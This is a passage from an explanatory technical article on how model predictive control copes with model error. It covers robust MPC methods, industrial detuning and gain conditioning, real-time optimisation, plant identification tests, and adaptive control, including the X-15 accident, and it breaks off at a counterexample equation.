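Describing the error more precisely can recover some of that margin. In *Min-max model predictive control of nonlinear systems*, Raimondo, Limon and colleagues separate errors that depend on the state and input from errors that don't. The reactor needs less than 2 units of heating to rest near its limit, so a heater error of 0.1 per unit adds less than 0.2 degrees there, instead of the 0.5 in the original bound. An engineer could then plan for the reactor to rest at about 8.8 degrees instead of 8.

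### Alternatives to a fixed tube

Other methods start from different knowledge about the error, or spend more computation to reduce the margin.

| Method | What engineers must know | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear tube MPC | A bound on the one-step error | Limits hold and a plan remains, for every permitted error | Little extra computation, but wider margins than necessary |
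| Min-max MPC with feedback policies | The same bound | The same, often from more starting states | Computation that grows exponentially with the length of the plan |
| Matrix-inequality MPC | A set of linear models that always contains the plant | Stability and limits for every model in the set | A harder optimisation at each step, and caution from using one linear rule |
| Scenario-tree MPC | Representative values of the uncertain parameters | Limits hold for the cases in the tree | Several plans to optimise together |
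| Chance-constrained MPC | The probability distribution of the errors | Limits hold with a chosen probability | Less caution, but some violations |
| Nonlinear tube MPC | An error bound, and how fast feedback closes gaps everywhere | As for linear tube MPC | Difficult analysis in advance, and often wide margins |

Min-max MPC chooses the plan with the best worst case. If the plan is a single sequence of inputs, it has the same weakness as the reactor without correction, and Raimondo and colleagues warn that the results can be extremely conservative. In 1998 Scokaert and Mayne proposed planning different inputs for different disturbances. The reactor's plan would then contain one input for a first error of 1 and another for a first error of −1. Two branches of the plan must use the same inputs until their disturbances differ, because an input cannot depend on future disturbances. For a linear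 plant with ordinary limits and costs, the controller only has to check the extreme disturbances.

A ten-minute plan for the reactor has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extreme sequences. With three independent disturbances there are 8¹⁰, more than a billion. Raimondo and colleagues write that optimising over feedback policies may be impossible even for linear models. They describe a compromise in which the optimiser adjusts only a few parameters of a policy with a fixed form. Tube MPC is a simple case. Fixing the form reduces the size of the errors a controller can tolerate. With the correction of −0.8, the reactor's tube works for error bounds up to 3.125, at which point the corrections alone need the full input range. With a free choice of policy, the bound could reach 3.5, the most that any controller can withstand.

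Because a min-max controller always prepares for the worst case, Raimondo and colleagues can guarantee only that the plant ends up near its target, even if the real disturbances vanish. They describe two remedies, a different cost function and a switch to a fixed control rule near the target.

Kothare, Balakrishnan and Morari proposed a method in 1996 for plants whose model coefficients are uncertain. The engineer specifies a set of linear models, for instance every heater effect between 0.4 and 0.6 degrees per unit, and the real coefficients may vary over time within that set. At each step the optimiser looks for one linear feedback rule and a region around the target. Under that rule, a quadratic measure of distance from the target must shrink for every model in the set, and the limits must hold throughout the region. The optimiser only has to check the extreme models. The conditions are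 linear matrix inequalities, which computers can solve reliably but more slowly than the optimisation in ordinary MPC.

From x = 10, the reactor's rule could be u = −0.5x, which needs at most 5 units of cooling and leaves 60% to 70% of the deviation after a minute. Once the deviation is below 5, the optimiser can switch to u = −x, which leaves 30% to 50%. The basic method doesn't cover a feed that stays warm, because it allows for uncertainty only in the coefficients and has no term for a lasting disturbance.

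*Robust optimization for MPC* (Houska and Villanueva, 2019) compares tubes and min-max methods with scenario trees. A scenario tree branches like the plans of Scokaert and Mayne, but only into a few chosen cases. For example, low, expected and high values of two uncertain parameters give nine combinations. If the tree branches only in the first minute, the optimiser plans for nine futures together, whereas branching in each of ten minutes would give about 3.5 billion. The plant stays within its limits in the nine cases if the model is otherwise right. A nonlinear plant may behave worse at some value between them, so a guarantee for all values needs a further proof. Lucia (2025) teaches the method with a polymerisation reactor that has eight states and three inputs and is run to produce as much polymer as possible.

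Engineers can also draw the scenarios at random. For a convex problem in which the optimiser adjusts ten numbers, about 950 independent samples are enough to give 99.9999% confidence that the plan has at most a 5% chance of breaking its limits. The samples must come from the same distribution as the real errors, which is as hard to check as an error bound.

Chance-constrained MPC lets the designer directly set the probability of staying within a limit. Suppose the reactor's errors are independent from minute to minute and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. With the correction of −0.8, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.58 degrees, and a margin of 0.95 keeps the temperature within its limit 95% of the time. The planned temperature can then settle at 9.05 instead of 8, but the reactor would be over its limit for an average of 72 minutes a day. That may be acceptable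 if the limit protects product quality, but not if exceeding it could burst the vessel. The 95% figure also depends on the errors being independent. If each error had the same spread but persisted for hours, as a wrong heater gain does, the reactor would be over its limit 17% of the time. The controller still enforces input limits at all times.

### Tubes for nonlinear plants

In a linear model, the gap between plant and plan behaves the same way at every temperature, so one calculation gives the tube for all of them. In a nonlinear plant, the gap may shrink quickly near one operating point and grow near another. Engineers then need a feedback rule that reduces a suitable measure of the gap to at most ρ times its size before the next error arrives, with a single ρ below 1 that holds throughout the operating region. If each error adds at most c, the gap stays below c/(1 − ρ). For the reactor,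 ρ = 0.5 and c = 1, so the bound is 2. Finding such a ρ is hard for physical models and harder still for neural networks.

Falugi and Mayne, in *Tube-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems with unstructured uncertainty*, use two MPC controllers. The first computes a reference path within tightened limits, and the second steers the real plant back towards that path. The second controller's optimal cost measures the gap between the plant and the path, and they prove a bound of the form c/(1 − ρ) on this cost. They also say that calculating the tube explicitly is virtually impossible.

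Falugi and Mayne choose the tightened limits by simulation. They run many combinations of starting states, targets and disturbances, tighten the limits if any run breaks a real limit, and loosen them if every run stays well inside. They acknowledge that this cannot ensure the plant always stays within the real limits. The theorem holds for tightened limits that leave enough room for the tube, and the simulations only give evidence that the chosen ones do.

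### Turning missing dynamics into a disturbance

Everything so far assumes the error has a fixed bound. Errors from missing dynamics, such as an unmodelled delay, instead grow with the controller's moves. Falugi and Mayne deal with this by limiting the signal that drives the missing part. Suppose a signal φ of size at most s can produce an error of at most γ(s), where γ is a known increasing function. If the controller keeps φ small enough that γ(s) ≤ c, the missing dynamics can be treated as a disturbance of at most c. The missing part must also start close enough to rest that the remaining effect of earlier inputs doesn't exceed c.

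One example is a simulated 30-megawatt solar power plant, where a pump sends fluid through a field of collectors. The model includes twelve temperatures but omits the dynamics of the power station that receives the heat. The resulting error is at most 0.19 times the difference between the flow and its resting value of 5.53. To keep the error below 0.48, the flow must stay within about 2.5 of that value, which raises its lower limit from 0.8 to 3 and leaves the upper limit at 8. Part of this range is reserved for the correction, so the plan may use flows from 3.4 to 7, half the original range. The temperature limits tighten much less, from 290–620 to 295–615 kelvin.

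For the reactor, suppose the heater gain is right but the heat arrives one minute late. The delay causes an error equal to half the latest change in the input. Limiting that change to 1 unit per minute keeps the error to 0.5 degrees, and with outside disturbances of 0.5 the bound is again |w| ≤ 1. But the limit also applies to the corrections. With a correction of −0.8, the corrections alone could require changes of 4 units per minute. The bound would then be 2.5 and the tube would extend 5 degrees on each side, with no room to change the planned input. A gentler correction of −0.4 requires changes of at most 0.8 units per minute, which leaves 0.2 for the plan. The tube then extends 3.3 degrees on each side, and the plan may go up to 6.7.

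## How do plants run close to their limits on a wrong model?

Most of the applications that Qin and Badgwell counted ran on wrong models without tubes or worst-case optimisation. Among the applications whose industry the vendors named, two thirds were in refining. Only Honeywell's product tuned itself for the worst case. With the others, engineers relied on cautious tuning, limits that the controller was allowed to exceed, and rules for switching the controller off. None of these methods comes with a proof that the plant will stay within its limits.

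### Why robust MPC stayed out of most plants

*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) reported that almost every MPC package calculated how uncertain its models were, but that the controllers didn't explicitly use the result. If a model was very uncertain, an engineer could only discard it or make the controller more cautious with the affected inputs and outputs. This seems to contradict the earlier survey, especially as Forbes worked at Honeywell. A possible explanation is that Honeywell's product used the estimates to calculate its tuning in advance, while Forbes and colleagues were referring to the optimisation that a controller repeats every minute.

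Mayne helped develop tube MPC, but *Robust and Stochastic MPC* (Mayne, 2015) asks whether research on these methods is going in the right direction. Mayne writes that the process industry avoids hard limits on the state because a plant with them would need a separate recovery procedure for when the optimiser finds no acceptable plan.

The calculations also grow too large. Mayne's example of a modest plant has 150 states, 50 inputs and about 50 constrained outputs. To keep the optimisation manageable, even ordinary MPC can plan at most ten steps ahead. A controller that had to respect the limits in several thousand sampled futures would face about 100,000 constraints. For nonlinear plants, a robust optimiser should choose a feedback rule for every step of the plan. That looks harder than designing one good rule in advance, which MPC was supposed to avoid.

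Most of the people who look after the controllers are not control experts, and Mayne argues that they should be able to understand what the controller is doing. Forbes and colleagues describe operators who switch MPC off when they don't understand its moves and sometimes leave it off for the rest of the shift. Many practitioners prefer a simple model with a gain, a delay and a time constant to a more accurate one, because a non-expert can judge whether those three numbers are plausible.

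Mayne proposes doing the difficult calculation before the controller starts. Engineers would search for tightened limits that keep the real plant within its actual limits from every starting state and under every permitted disturbance, or under a large random sample of disturbances if staying within the limits with a chosen probability is enough. An ordinary MPC would then steer the plant back to a path planned under the tightened limits, as in Falugi and Mayne's controller for a solar power plant. Mayne presents the scheme only as evidence that simpler controllers are possible.

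Publications from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the gap remains, though they mostly concern industries other than refining. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) finds that engineers often handle uncertainty only through simplified assumptions or cautious rule-based margins, because calculating how uncertainty spreads through the predictions is intractable in practice. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) reports that PID control, the standard simple feedback loop, still dominates in crystallisation. Even ordinary MPC is uncommon there, and the paper describes robust MPC as the natural next step after it.

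### Smaller and slower moves

Engineers mostly deal with model error by making the controller gentler, which they call detuning. A common way to do this is a penalty on moves, which has the same effect as making only a fraction λ of each calculated move. On a plant that settles between moves, let e be the remaining error and Gm the model's gain. The controller picks the change in input Δu that minimises

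(e − Gm·Δu)² + s·Δu²

where s is the weight of the penalty. The answer is the full move, e/Gm, multiplied by

λ = Gm²/(Gm² + s)

For the reactor, with a model gain of 5, a penalty weight of s = 25 halves each move, and s = 225 cuts it to a tenth. The penalty leaves no lasting error, because it is zero once the heating stops changing. But the right weight is hard to guess, so engineers find a good one largely by trial and error. In an example with one input and one output, Forbes and colleagues find reasonable values anywhere from 10 to 1,000.

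On a plant with several inputs, the same penalty mainly slows moves in directions where the plant hardly responds. On the distillation column described earlier, a controller with s = 0.01 makes 99.7% of the calculated move in the strong direction but only 2% in the weak one, where the model is least reliable.

A reference trajectory has a similar effect, but works by changing the goal. The controller follows a curve that leads gradually from the present temperature to the setpoint, and a slower curve tolerates a larger model error. But the controller may resist a helpful disturbance. If the reactor is at 8 degrees, the setpoint is 5 and a cold feed cools it faster than the curve, the controller adds heat to slow the cooling. Honeywell's product therefore uses a funnel, a range that narrows towards the setpoint, and does nothing while the predicted temperature stays inside it.

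Detuning a controller makes it respond more gently, so it removes disturbances more slowly. The plant then has to stay further from its limit, which reduces production. Qin and Badgwell write that the trade-off between performance and robustness was generally unclear, so engineers couldn't tell when a model was accurate enough for a particular controller. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, warn that tuning cannot simply compensate for a poor model.

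Engineers can also assign part of the control to a faster loop. In the column, MPC could set the reflux and the setpoint of a temperature loop, which adjusts the boilup many times a minute. If that temperature follows the bottom composition closely, reflux then hardly affects the bottom product. In the ideal case, the column's relative gain falls from about 35 to 1, and the controller no longer needs two large moves that nearly cancel. Darby and colleagues recall that early MPC engineers often removed such temperature loops to simplify their models, and lost speed and robustness by doing so.

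### Limits that give way

Output limits in MPC are mostly soft, so the optimiser weighs a violation against the other terms in its objective. Suppose each extra degree in the reactor earns 1 unit of profit, and exceeding the limit by q degrees incurs a penalty of 5q². The best plan then exceeds the limit by 0.1 degrees all the time, even with a perfect model. A heavier penalty shrinks the excess but never removes it. Engineers can also set the controller's limit somewhat below the real one, a rule-based margin of the kind manufacturers use.

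If a large disturbance makes it impossible to respect every limit, a single penalty function spreads the violations over all of them according to their weights. Engineers would rather violate the less important limits first, so several products let them rank the limits. Aspen's DMC-plus, for example, chooses targets for the most important outputs first, then chooses the best targets it can for the others without making the first group worse.

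Model error can stop a controller from holding steady at a limit, even if the controller otherwise works well. *Real-time nonlinear model predictive control framework for event-triggered switching* (2026) tests a controller for batch polymerisation that tries to run exactly at a temperature limit, 0.7 degrees above the setpoint. In the worst of three scenarios, prediction errors made the controller repeatedly reach the limit and back away from it between one measurement and the next. It still controlled the temperature better than PID, with mean deviations of 0.30 to 0.39 degrees across the scenarios, compared with 0.60 to 5.23 degrees for PID.

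### Giving up poorly known directions

Sometimes it is best to ignore an uncertain gain. Honeywell's product breaks the gain matrix into independent directions and discards those with gains below a threshold. For the column, full inversion needed two moves of almost 40 to raise the top composition by 1 and leave the bottom unchanged. A controller that uses only the strong direction raises reflux and lowers boilup by 0.22 each, which changes the top by 0.39 and the bottom by 0.49. Those changes are far from the requested 1 and 0, but an error of 20% in either input would hardly matter.

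A move penalty doesn't fully replace this method. If the model has the wrong sign in the weak direction, making smaller moves only slows the divergence, while dropping the direction avoids it. Qin and Badgwell suggest that it may be better to neglect directions whose gains are small compared with the model's uncertainty.

They also describe a simulation by Grosdidier and colleagues of a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. An oxygen analyser fails, leaving the controller with two temperatures, one in the regenerator bed and one in the flue gas. Both respond to the inputs in almost the same way. A supervising routine detects this and controls only the flue gas temperature, which the engineers had given priority. Without the routine, the loss of the oxygen measurement alone causes the controller to make erratic and unacceptable moves, even though both temperature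 measurements are sound.

### Simulating and switching off

Before connecting a controller, engineers simulate setpoint changes, disturbances and violations of the main limits, with the original model and with altered ones. But even twenty limits can be active or inactive in more than a million combinations. Qin and Badgwell would prefer algorithms that are stable by design in all these cases, at least when the model is exact, but no product of the time made full use of the theory behind such algorithms. Industrial engineers didn't see stability as a serious problem. They wanted to know which variables to control, when a model is good enough to end the plant test, and how to find out why a controller performs poorly.

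The products also have rules for failed measurements. If a critical measurement fails, DMC-plus and Honeywell's product switch themselves off immediately. If a less important one fails, they keep running and use the model's prediction in its place, so they have no feedback for that output. Running the reactor this way would be dangerous, because with a heater 20% stronger than modelled it would settle at 12 degrees while the controller reported 10.

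DMC-plus also switches off if it cannot find a steady state in which a level stops rising or falling, or if its plan ends far from its target steady state. Darby and colleagues say that most controllers now require plans to end at the target, which amounts to a terminal constraint and helps stability. Mayne writes that most process applications use no terminal constraint, so it seems that either practice varies or they are counting different things.

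A plant can tolerate an MPC controller that switches itself off because the simple loops below it keep running. Engineers can also give those loops a separate fallback arrangement for such times. But a reactor at 9.9 degrees is no further from its limit after MPC has stopped, so somebody has to watch it. Forbes and colleagues see an advantage in using several small controllers instead of one large one, since a fault in one leaves most of the plant under control. Operators can also restrict MPC without switching it off by setting the upper and lower limits of an input so close together that the controller can hardly move it, but this removes most of the benefit of MPC.

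### How an optimiser finds errors in the gains

At every step, most MPC products first calculate the most profitable steady state within the limits, using only the model's gains. Suppose the model has two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = u₁ + u₂
y₂ = u₁ + 1.02u₂

Let y₁ be at its limit, and let a higher y₂ earn money. To raise y₂ by 1 without changing y₁, the optimiser lowers u₁ by 50 and raises u₂ by 50. The plant's response depends on the last gain:

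| True value of the last gain | Change in y₁ | Change in y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0 | +2 |
| 1.02 | 0 | +1 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0 | −1 |

A 4% error in one gain is enough to reverse the result. The determinant of the gain matrix is 0.02 in the model but −0.02 in the plant, so the optimiser moves the inputs in the wrong direction. Because y₂ has fallen by 1, it is now 2 below its target, and the controller applies another 100 units in the same direction. The shortfall doubles with every feedback correction until an input reaches its limit.

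Once the outputs are at their limits, the optimiser can only increase profit through combinations of inputs whose effects on those outputs nearly cancel. A small error in one gain then determines whether a move looks profitable. Because the optimiser picks the combination that looks best, it tends to pick those that the model makes look better than they are.

If the last gain is really 1.00, the controller can't move the plant's two outputs separately, and Darby and colleagues call this a fictitious degree of freedom. *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (2022) says that industrial models fitted to plant data typically contain degrees of freedom that are very small or don't physically exist. Darby and colleagues write that the problem grows with model size. It usually appears when the main inputs have reached their limits and weaker ones have to take over, and it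 can make the plant cycle or become unstable.

Measurement noise can cause large changes in the targets even if all the gains are right. If the optimiser aims for the point where both outputs are at their limits, an error of 0.1 in the measurement of y₂ shifts the targets for both inputs by 5 units. Qin and Badgwell report that targets calculated by linear programming, which always lie at a corner of the permitted region, may bounce around for this reason. Engineers filter the measurements or penalise changes in the targets, but this also delays the response to real disturbances.

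A more direct remedy is to repair the gains. If engineers believe that the two outputs always move together, they change 1.02 to 1.00, and the optimiser no longer acts to separate them. They need to be right about that, because if the outputs are independent in the plant but not in the model, the controller never uses the plant's full potential, according to the patent *Methods and Articles for Detecting, Verifying, and Repairing Collinearity in a Model*.

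Repairs can also interfere with one another. In an example on slides from APCpapers, engineers adjust one gain so that the relative gain of a two-by-two combination of inputs and outputs becomes an acceptable 11, but this raises the relative gain of an overlapping combination from 6.78 to 16.5. Engineers usually keep going through the combinations until all are acceptable. The largest application in Qin and Badgwell's survey, with 603 outputs and 283 inputs, has about 7.2 billion of them, though many of its gains are presumably zero. Sanborn's *Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control* also describes the current methods as time-consuming.

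The discretization paper avoids this repetition by rounding all gains to a fixed set of values. If those values are powers of 1.1, for example, rounding changes no gain by more than 5%. In every two-by-two combination, the two products in the determinant are then either equal or at least 9% apart. When they are equal, the optimiser treats the combination as a single degree of freedom, and when they differ, no relative gain exceeds 11. Problems with three or more inputs can remain.

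### Correcting the economic optimum

Some plants run an economic optimiser above MPC, called real-time optimisation (RTO). In its classic form, the software repeatedly waits for the plant to settle, fits the parameters of a detailed steady-state model to the measurements, calculates the best inputs and sends them down as setpoints.

A model with the wrong structure can be refitted to match every measurement and still give the wrong optimum. Suppose the real profit from an input u is 8u − u², which peaks at 16 when u = 4. The model is θu − 2u², and the software adjusts θ until the model reproduces the measured profit. Starting from u = 2, it measures a profit of 12, sets θ to 10 and moves to the model's optimum, u = 2.5. After a few more rounds it stops at u = 2.67. The measured and predicted profits there are both 14.2, so refitting no longer changes θ, although the plant earns 11% less than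 it could.

The model has the right value at that point but the wrong slope. It predicts that increasing u slightly would add no profit, but the plant's profit still rises by 2.67 per unit of u. Modifier adaptation, which Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin set out in 2009, corrects the optimisation problem without changing the model's parameters. After each round, the software adds a term to the model's profit so that its slope matches the one measured on the plant. In the example, the input then moves from 2.67 to 3.33, 3.67 and 3.83, and approaches 4.

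The method corrects each limit in the same way. Let g(u) be the model's prediction of a limited quantity, gₚ(u) its real value and uₖ the present input. The optimiser replaces g(u) by

g(u) + [gₚ(uₖ) − g(uₖ)] + [gₚ′(uₖ) − g′(uₖ)]·(u − uₖ)

The first bracket corrects the value, as the bias update does, and the second corrects the slope. If the inputs stop changing, the corrected model matches the plant's limit values and all its slopes at that point. The point therefore meets the plant's first-order conditions for an optimum, even though the model is still wrong elsewhere.

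This guarantee holds only if the inputs settle and engineers can measure the slopes. If the model's profit were θu − 0.5u², which is too flat, full corrections would send the input back and forth between 2.67 and 5.33 forever, and engineers would have to make smaller moves. Measuring the slopes means varying each input and waiting for the plant to settle. On a plant as fast as the reactor, which settles in 44 minutes, testing 50 inputs one at a time would take about 37 hours, and prices or feed may have changed by then.

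Where the optimum lies on a limit, correcting the value alone may be enough. Suppose the plant earns more the higher u is, and the model says that 1.5u + 2.5 must not exceed 10, while the real limit is 2u + 2 ≤ 10. The model allows u = 5, but the plant allows only 4. After each move, the software measures the gap between the real quantity and the prediction and adds it to the next prediction:

| Move | Input u | Real value (limit 10) | Measured gap |
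|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 9.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 10.22 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 9.93 | 1.48 |

The input converges to 4, the true optimum, although the model's slope remains wrong. But the first and third moves break the limit, the first by a wide margin. Correcting the slope as well would bring the input to 4 at the second move, because this limit is a straight line. The first move would still reach 12, because a correction based on measurements can't prevent a violation that happens before the first measurement.

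Starting inside the limit and making half-size moves avoids this problem. From u = 3, the inputs are 3.67, 3.89 and 3.96, and the real values rise from 8 to 9.33, 9.78 and 9.93. The real value does not cross 10 as long as the true slope is at most 3, twice the model's, and nothing else disturbs the plant. To rely on this method, engineers therefore need to know how wrong the model's slope could be.

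## How do engineers measure and correct model error?

To find out how wrong a model is, engineers have to compare it with the plant. Ordinary operation seldom gives them suitable data, so they usually disturb the plant on purpose. Control engineers use the term "identification" for building or correcting a model from measured inputs and outputs. Zhu (2002), in *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification*, describes identification as the most difficult and time-consuming work in an MPC project.

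### Why operating records mislead

A plant that has run for years has millions of recorded measurements, but most of them come from periods when a controller was setting the inputs. Suppose a control loop sets the reactor's heating to u = −0.8x, and the feed is sometimes warm for hours (w = 1) and sometimes cold (w = −1). With the warm feed, the reactor settles at x = 2 with u = −1.6, and with the cold feed, it settles at x = −2 with u = 1.6. An engineer who plots these records finds that more heating goes with a lower temperature and calculates a gain of −1.25. This is the inverse of the controller's −0.8, not the plant's response to heating, which has a true gain of +5.

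Minute-by-minute data don't help either. If the reactor follows x⁺ = ax + bu + w, then under this loop it follows x⁺ = (a − 0.8b)x + w, and engineers can learn only that a − 0.8b = 0.5 from the records. The true values, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.1 and b = −0.5, which would mean that the heater cools the reactor. Another ten years of the same records would still fit both models.

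Engineers solve this with excitation, which means deliberately varying the inputs in ways the controller did not choose. If they add a random +1 or −1 to the heater signal, the two models predict responses in opposite directions, and a few hours of data are enough to tell them apart.

### Stepping the inputs

Qin and Badgwell describe how MPC vendors tested plants around 1999. Engineers first ran a short pre-test, in which they stepped each input, adjusted instruments and simple loops, and measured how long each output took to settle. In the main test, they usually stepped one input at a time, 8 to 15 times each, and made the response at least six times as large as the noise. They watched the plant around the clock for 5 to 15 days. Nobody could retune a loop during the test. Operators could intervene to avoid a critical situation, but they could not move several inputs in step, because it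 would then be impossible to tell which input had caused the response.

The steps vary in length because long ones reveal the gain and short ones reveal delays and other fast dynamics. If the reactor's temperature normally fluctuates by half a degree, the response has to be 3 degrees, which requires a step of 0.6 units. The reactor settles in 44 minutes, so 8 to 15 full steps take 6 to 11 hours. For a unit with 18 inputs and a settling time of two hours, the same calculation gives 12 to 22 days.

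A test also needs room below the limits, which a profitable plant may not have. Zhu, Xu and colleagues, in *Development and Application of an Integrated MPC Technology* (2008), describe tests in two parts of a Chinese plant that makes a raw material for polyester. In a solvent tower, 11 hours of automatic testing gave usable models for most of the inputs, but the models for measured disturbances remained poor. In the oxidation section, they planned to vary all 17 inputs together for 50 hours. But the plant was running 30% above its design capacity and kept hitting its limits. The worried operators refused to let all the inputs vary together and interrupted the test several times.

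### Fitting a model to the data

Engineers usually use least squares. For the reactor, the software finds the a and b that minimise the sum of (x⁺ − ax − bu)² over every minute of the test.

This version predicts one minute ahead from the measured temperature, and Qin and Badgwell warn that it gives biased results. Suppose the engineers switch the heating at random every minute, and the thermometer's noise has a tenth of the variance of the temperature. The fit then gives a = 0.82 instead of 0.9, however long the test lasts. With b correct but a too low, the model's gain, b/(1 − a), is about 2.8 instead of 5. Predictions for the next minute are barely less accurate, but the true gain is 1.8 times the model's, close to the factor of two at which the bias update stops converging.

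Output-error fitting avoids this bias by starting each prediction from the model's own previous prediction instead of the measurement. It works if the noise is independent from minute to minute, but the optimisation is harder and can get stuck at a poor solution.

A model with many coefficients can also fit the noise. Some products describe each response with 30 to 120 separate coefficients, while the reactor's equation has two. Adding coefficients never worsens the fit to the data used to build the model, so engineers should check the model on fresh data. Even this check can miss a serious error. If three inputs affect a temperature and one of them hardly moved in the fresh data, a model can predict the temperature well even if its gain for that input is completely wrong. Zhu therefore prefers a separate error estimate for each input-output pair.

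### Why a good fit can be bad for control

On the distillation column described earlier, a 3% error in the gain can make a controller that inverts the model diverge. Suppose engineers step the reflux and measure the change in the top composition, and noise makes each reading wrong by about a sixth of the response. Averaging 15 independent steps reduces the error in the gain to about 4%, which is good by most standards but still large enough to risk divergence on this column.

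Adding more single steps is an inefficient way to reduce the error. According to Zhu, engineers must double the size of the steps or quadruple the length of the test to halve it. Moving reflux and boilup together works better because the strong effects nearly cancel, which makes the weak one visible. These joint moves must be about 140 times as large as moves in the strong direction to produce an equally large response.

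A controller that regulates both compositions makes such joint moves by itself. This is one argument for a closed-loop test, in which the controller stays on. Such a test also disturbs production less, because the controller keeps the outputs near their setpoints. According to Zhu, theorists had shown by 1977 that feedback does no harm if engineers add enough excitation to the inputs or setpoints, but some researchers and engineers still wrongly believed that only tests without feedback could identify a plant. The fitting method does matter, because under feedback the inputs respond to past disturbances, and a method that does not model the disturbances can attribute some of their effect to the inputs. Output-error fitting, which engineers use to handle a noisy thermometer, has this weakness, so it can bias the model in a closed-loop test.

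*Towards a Low Cost and High Performance MPC* (Zhu and Patwardhan, 2012) describes a closed-loop test of a crude oil unit at Saudi Aramco's Ras Tanura refinery. The controller had 18 inputs and 35 outputs, and changes to the plant over almost five years of service had made its model inaccurate. Engineers varied all the inputs at once and finished the test in 4.5 days, compared with an estimated two to three weeks for the conventional method. Each day, software refitted the models and graded them from A to D by comparing their estimated errors with the size of the response. The share graded A or B rose from 26% after the first day to 51% after the fourth, and the engineers stopped once the most important models were good enough. Zhu's company sells this kind of software, so the time saved may be more than is typical. The paper also notes that engineers learn less about how an unfamiliar plant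 behaves when all the inputs change at once.

### From measurements to an error bound

The grades are based on a statistical estimate of the error, but tube MPC requires a bound that the error never exceeds. Set-membership identification provides this bound by keeping every parameter value consistent with all the measurements and an assumed limit on the disturbance.

Suppose the engineers know that the reactor's first coefficient is 0.9, that the heater adds between 0.25 and 0.75 degrees per unit in the first minute, and that outside disturbances never exceed 0.5 degrees. They measure for three minutes:

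| Temperature before | Heating | Temperature after | Heater effects that fit this minute | Effects that fit all minutes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.30 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| 2.30 | −5 | −0.38 | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| −0.38 | 5 | 2.61 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.59 |

In the first minute, for example, the heater contributed 2.30 degrees, give or take 0.5, so four times its effect per unit of power lies between 1.8 and 2.8. A model that uses 0.54, the middle of the range left after the test, is wrong by at most 0.05 per unit. That is 0.25 degrees at full power, and adding the disturbance gives an error bound of 0.75 degrees, down from 1.75 before the test. With a correction that halves the gap between plant and plan every minute, the tube shrinks from 3.5 degrees to 1.5, and the plan may go up to 8.5 degrees instead of 6.5.

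Larger inputs make each minute's measurement more informative. A single measurement gives a range 1/|u| wide, where u is the input, so a heating of 0.5 units gives a range of width 2, which excludes no values the engineers hadn't already ruled out.

With this method, engineers no longer assume a bound on the heater's error, but they still assume one on the disturbance, and the data cannot prove it. Suppose the true effect is 0.55 and a disturbance of 1 degree, which exceeds the assumed bound, arrives in the first minute. The measurement then gives a range from 0.675 to 0.925, which excludes the true value. If the next minute's range doesn't overlap with this one, the engineers know that an assumption was false. But if the next disturbance is −0.4 with full cooling, the range for that minute is 0.53 to 0.73. The two ranges overlap between 0.675 and 0.73, so the result looks precise but excludes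 the true value. An unmodelled delay can cause the same error.

Engineers can also learn a bound on the whole mismatch without assuming that only a few parameters are wrong. *Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch* (Tang, 2025) fits a frequency-dependent bound to recorded inputs and prediction errors. One test uses 500 simulated runs of a plant with an unmodelled delay of up to half a time unit. The learned bound is too cautious at most frequencies, but about 1% too low at some high ones. The theory guarantees only that a new run will probably satisfy the bound, provided that all the runs are independent and come from the same distribution.

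### When to test again

Zhu and Patwardhan propose detecting when a plant has drifted from its model by checking whether operators have switched off parts of the controller, whether inputs and outputs oscillate, and how much each output varies compared with the weeks after the last test. An output triggers a warning when it varies two, three or five times as much as it did then, depending on the application.

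But a large new disturbance or a bad setting can cause the same symptoms, and only model error justifies a new plant test. Normal operating data often can't distinguish these causes, again because of the lack of excitation. Zhu and Patwardhan therefore add three small sine waves (slow, medium and fast) to each setpoint in turn and compare the plant's response at these frequencies with the model's. If a weighted average of the three errors exceeds a threshold, for example 50%, the software raises an alarm or starts a full test.

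In a simulated example, the estimated errors were 15%, 65% and 320%, with a weighted average of 96%. The sine waves increased the output's standard deviation by 22%, while a normal plant test, in the authors' experience, increases it by 200%. Such a gentle test takes longer. The analysis used 20,000 samples, which a controller that measures once a minute needs two weeks to collect.

### Correcting the model during operation

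Adaptive control goes further and continuously corrects the model or the controller. A heater that weakens over the years would then cause no trouble, and nobody would have to schedule a test. But this approach can fail, as it did in early adaptive controllers.

The best-known accident involved the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. It raised its gain (here, how strongly it reacted to the aircraft's motion) until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, and was designed to keep the gain near that level. This let it adjust to thin and dense air without a model of either. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that this aircraft went out of control on 15 November 1967, at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. During the descent the controller went into a sustained oscillation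 with its gain too high. The aircraft broke up, and the pilot, Michael Adams, was killed.

NASA (2015) traces the start of the X-15's trouble to an ordinary commercial motor in an experiment on the wing, which arced at high altitude and sent electrical disturbances into critical systems. The experiment had flown without incident at lower altitudes, so the designers had considered it acceptable at all altitudes. Orr and colleagues examine the failures of the electrical power, the instruments and the flight control together, including their effect on the pilot's decisions. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), reproduced the strange behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, the aircraft's adaptive controller. The controller contributed to the accident, but it's hard to say whether it would have failed without the electrical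 fault.

### How a quiet plant can mislead an adaptive controller

By 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the plant had no dynamics beyond those the designer had allowed for. In 1985 Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample with the plant

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

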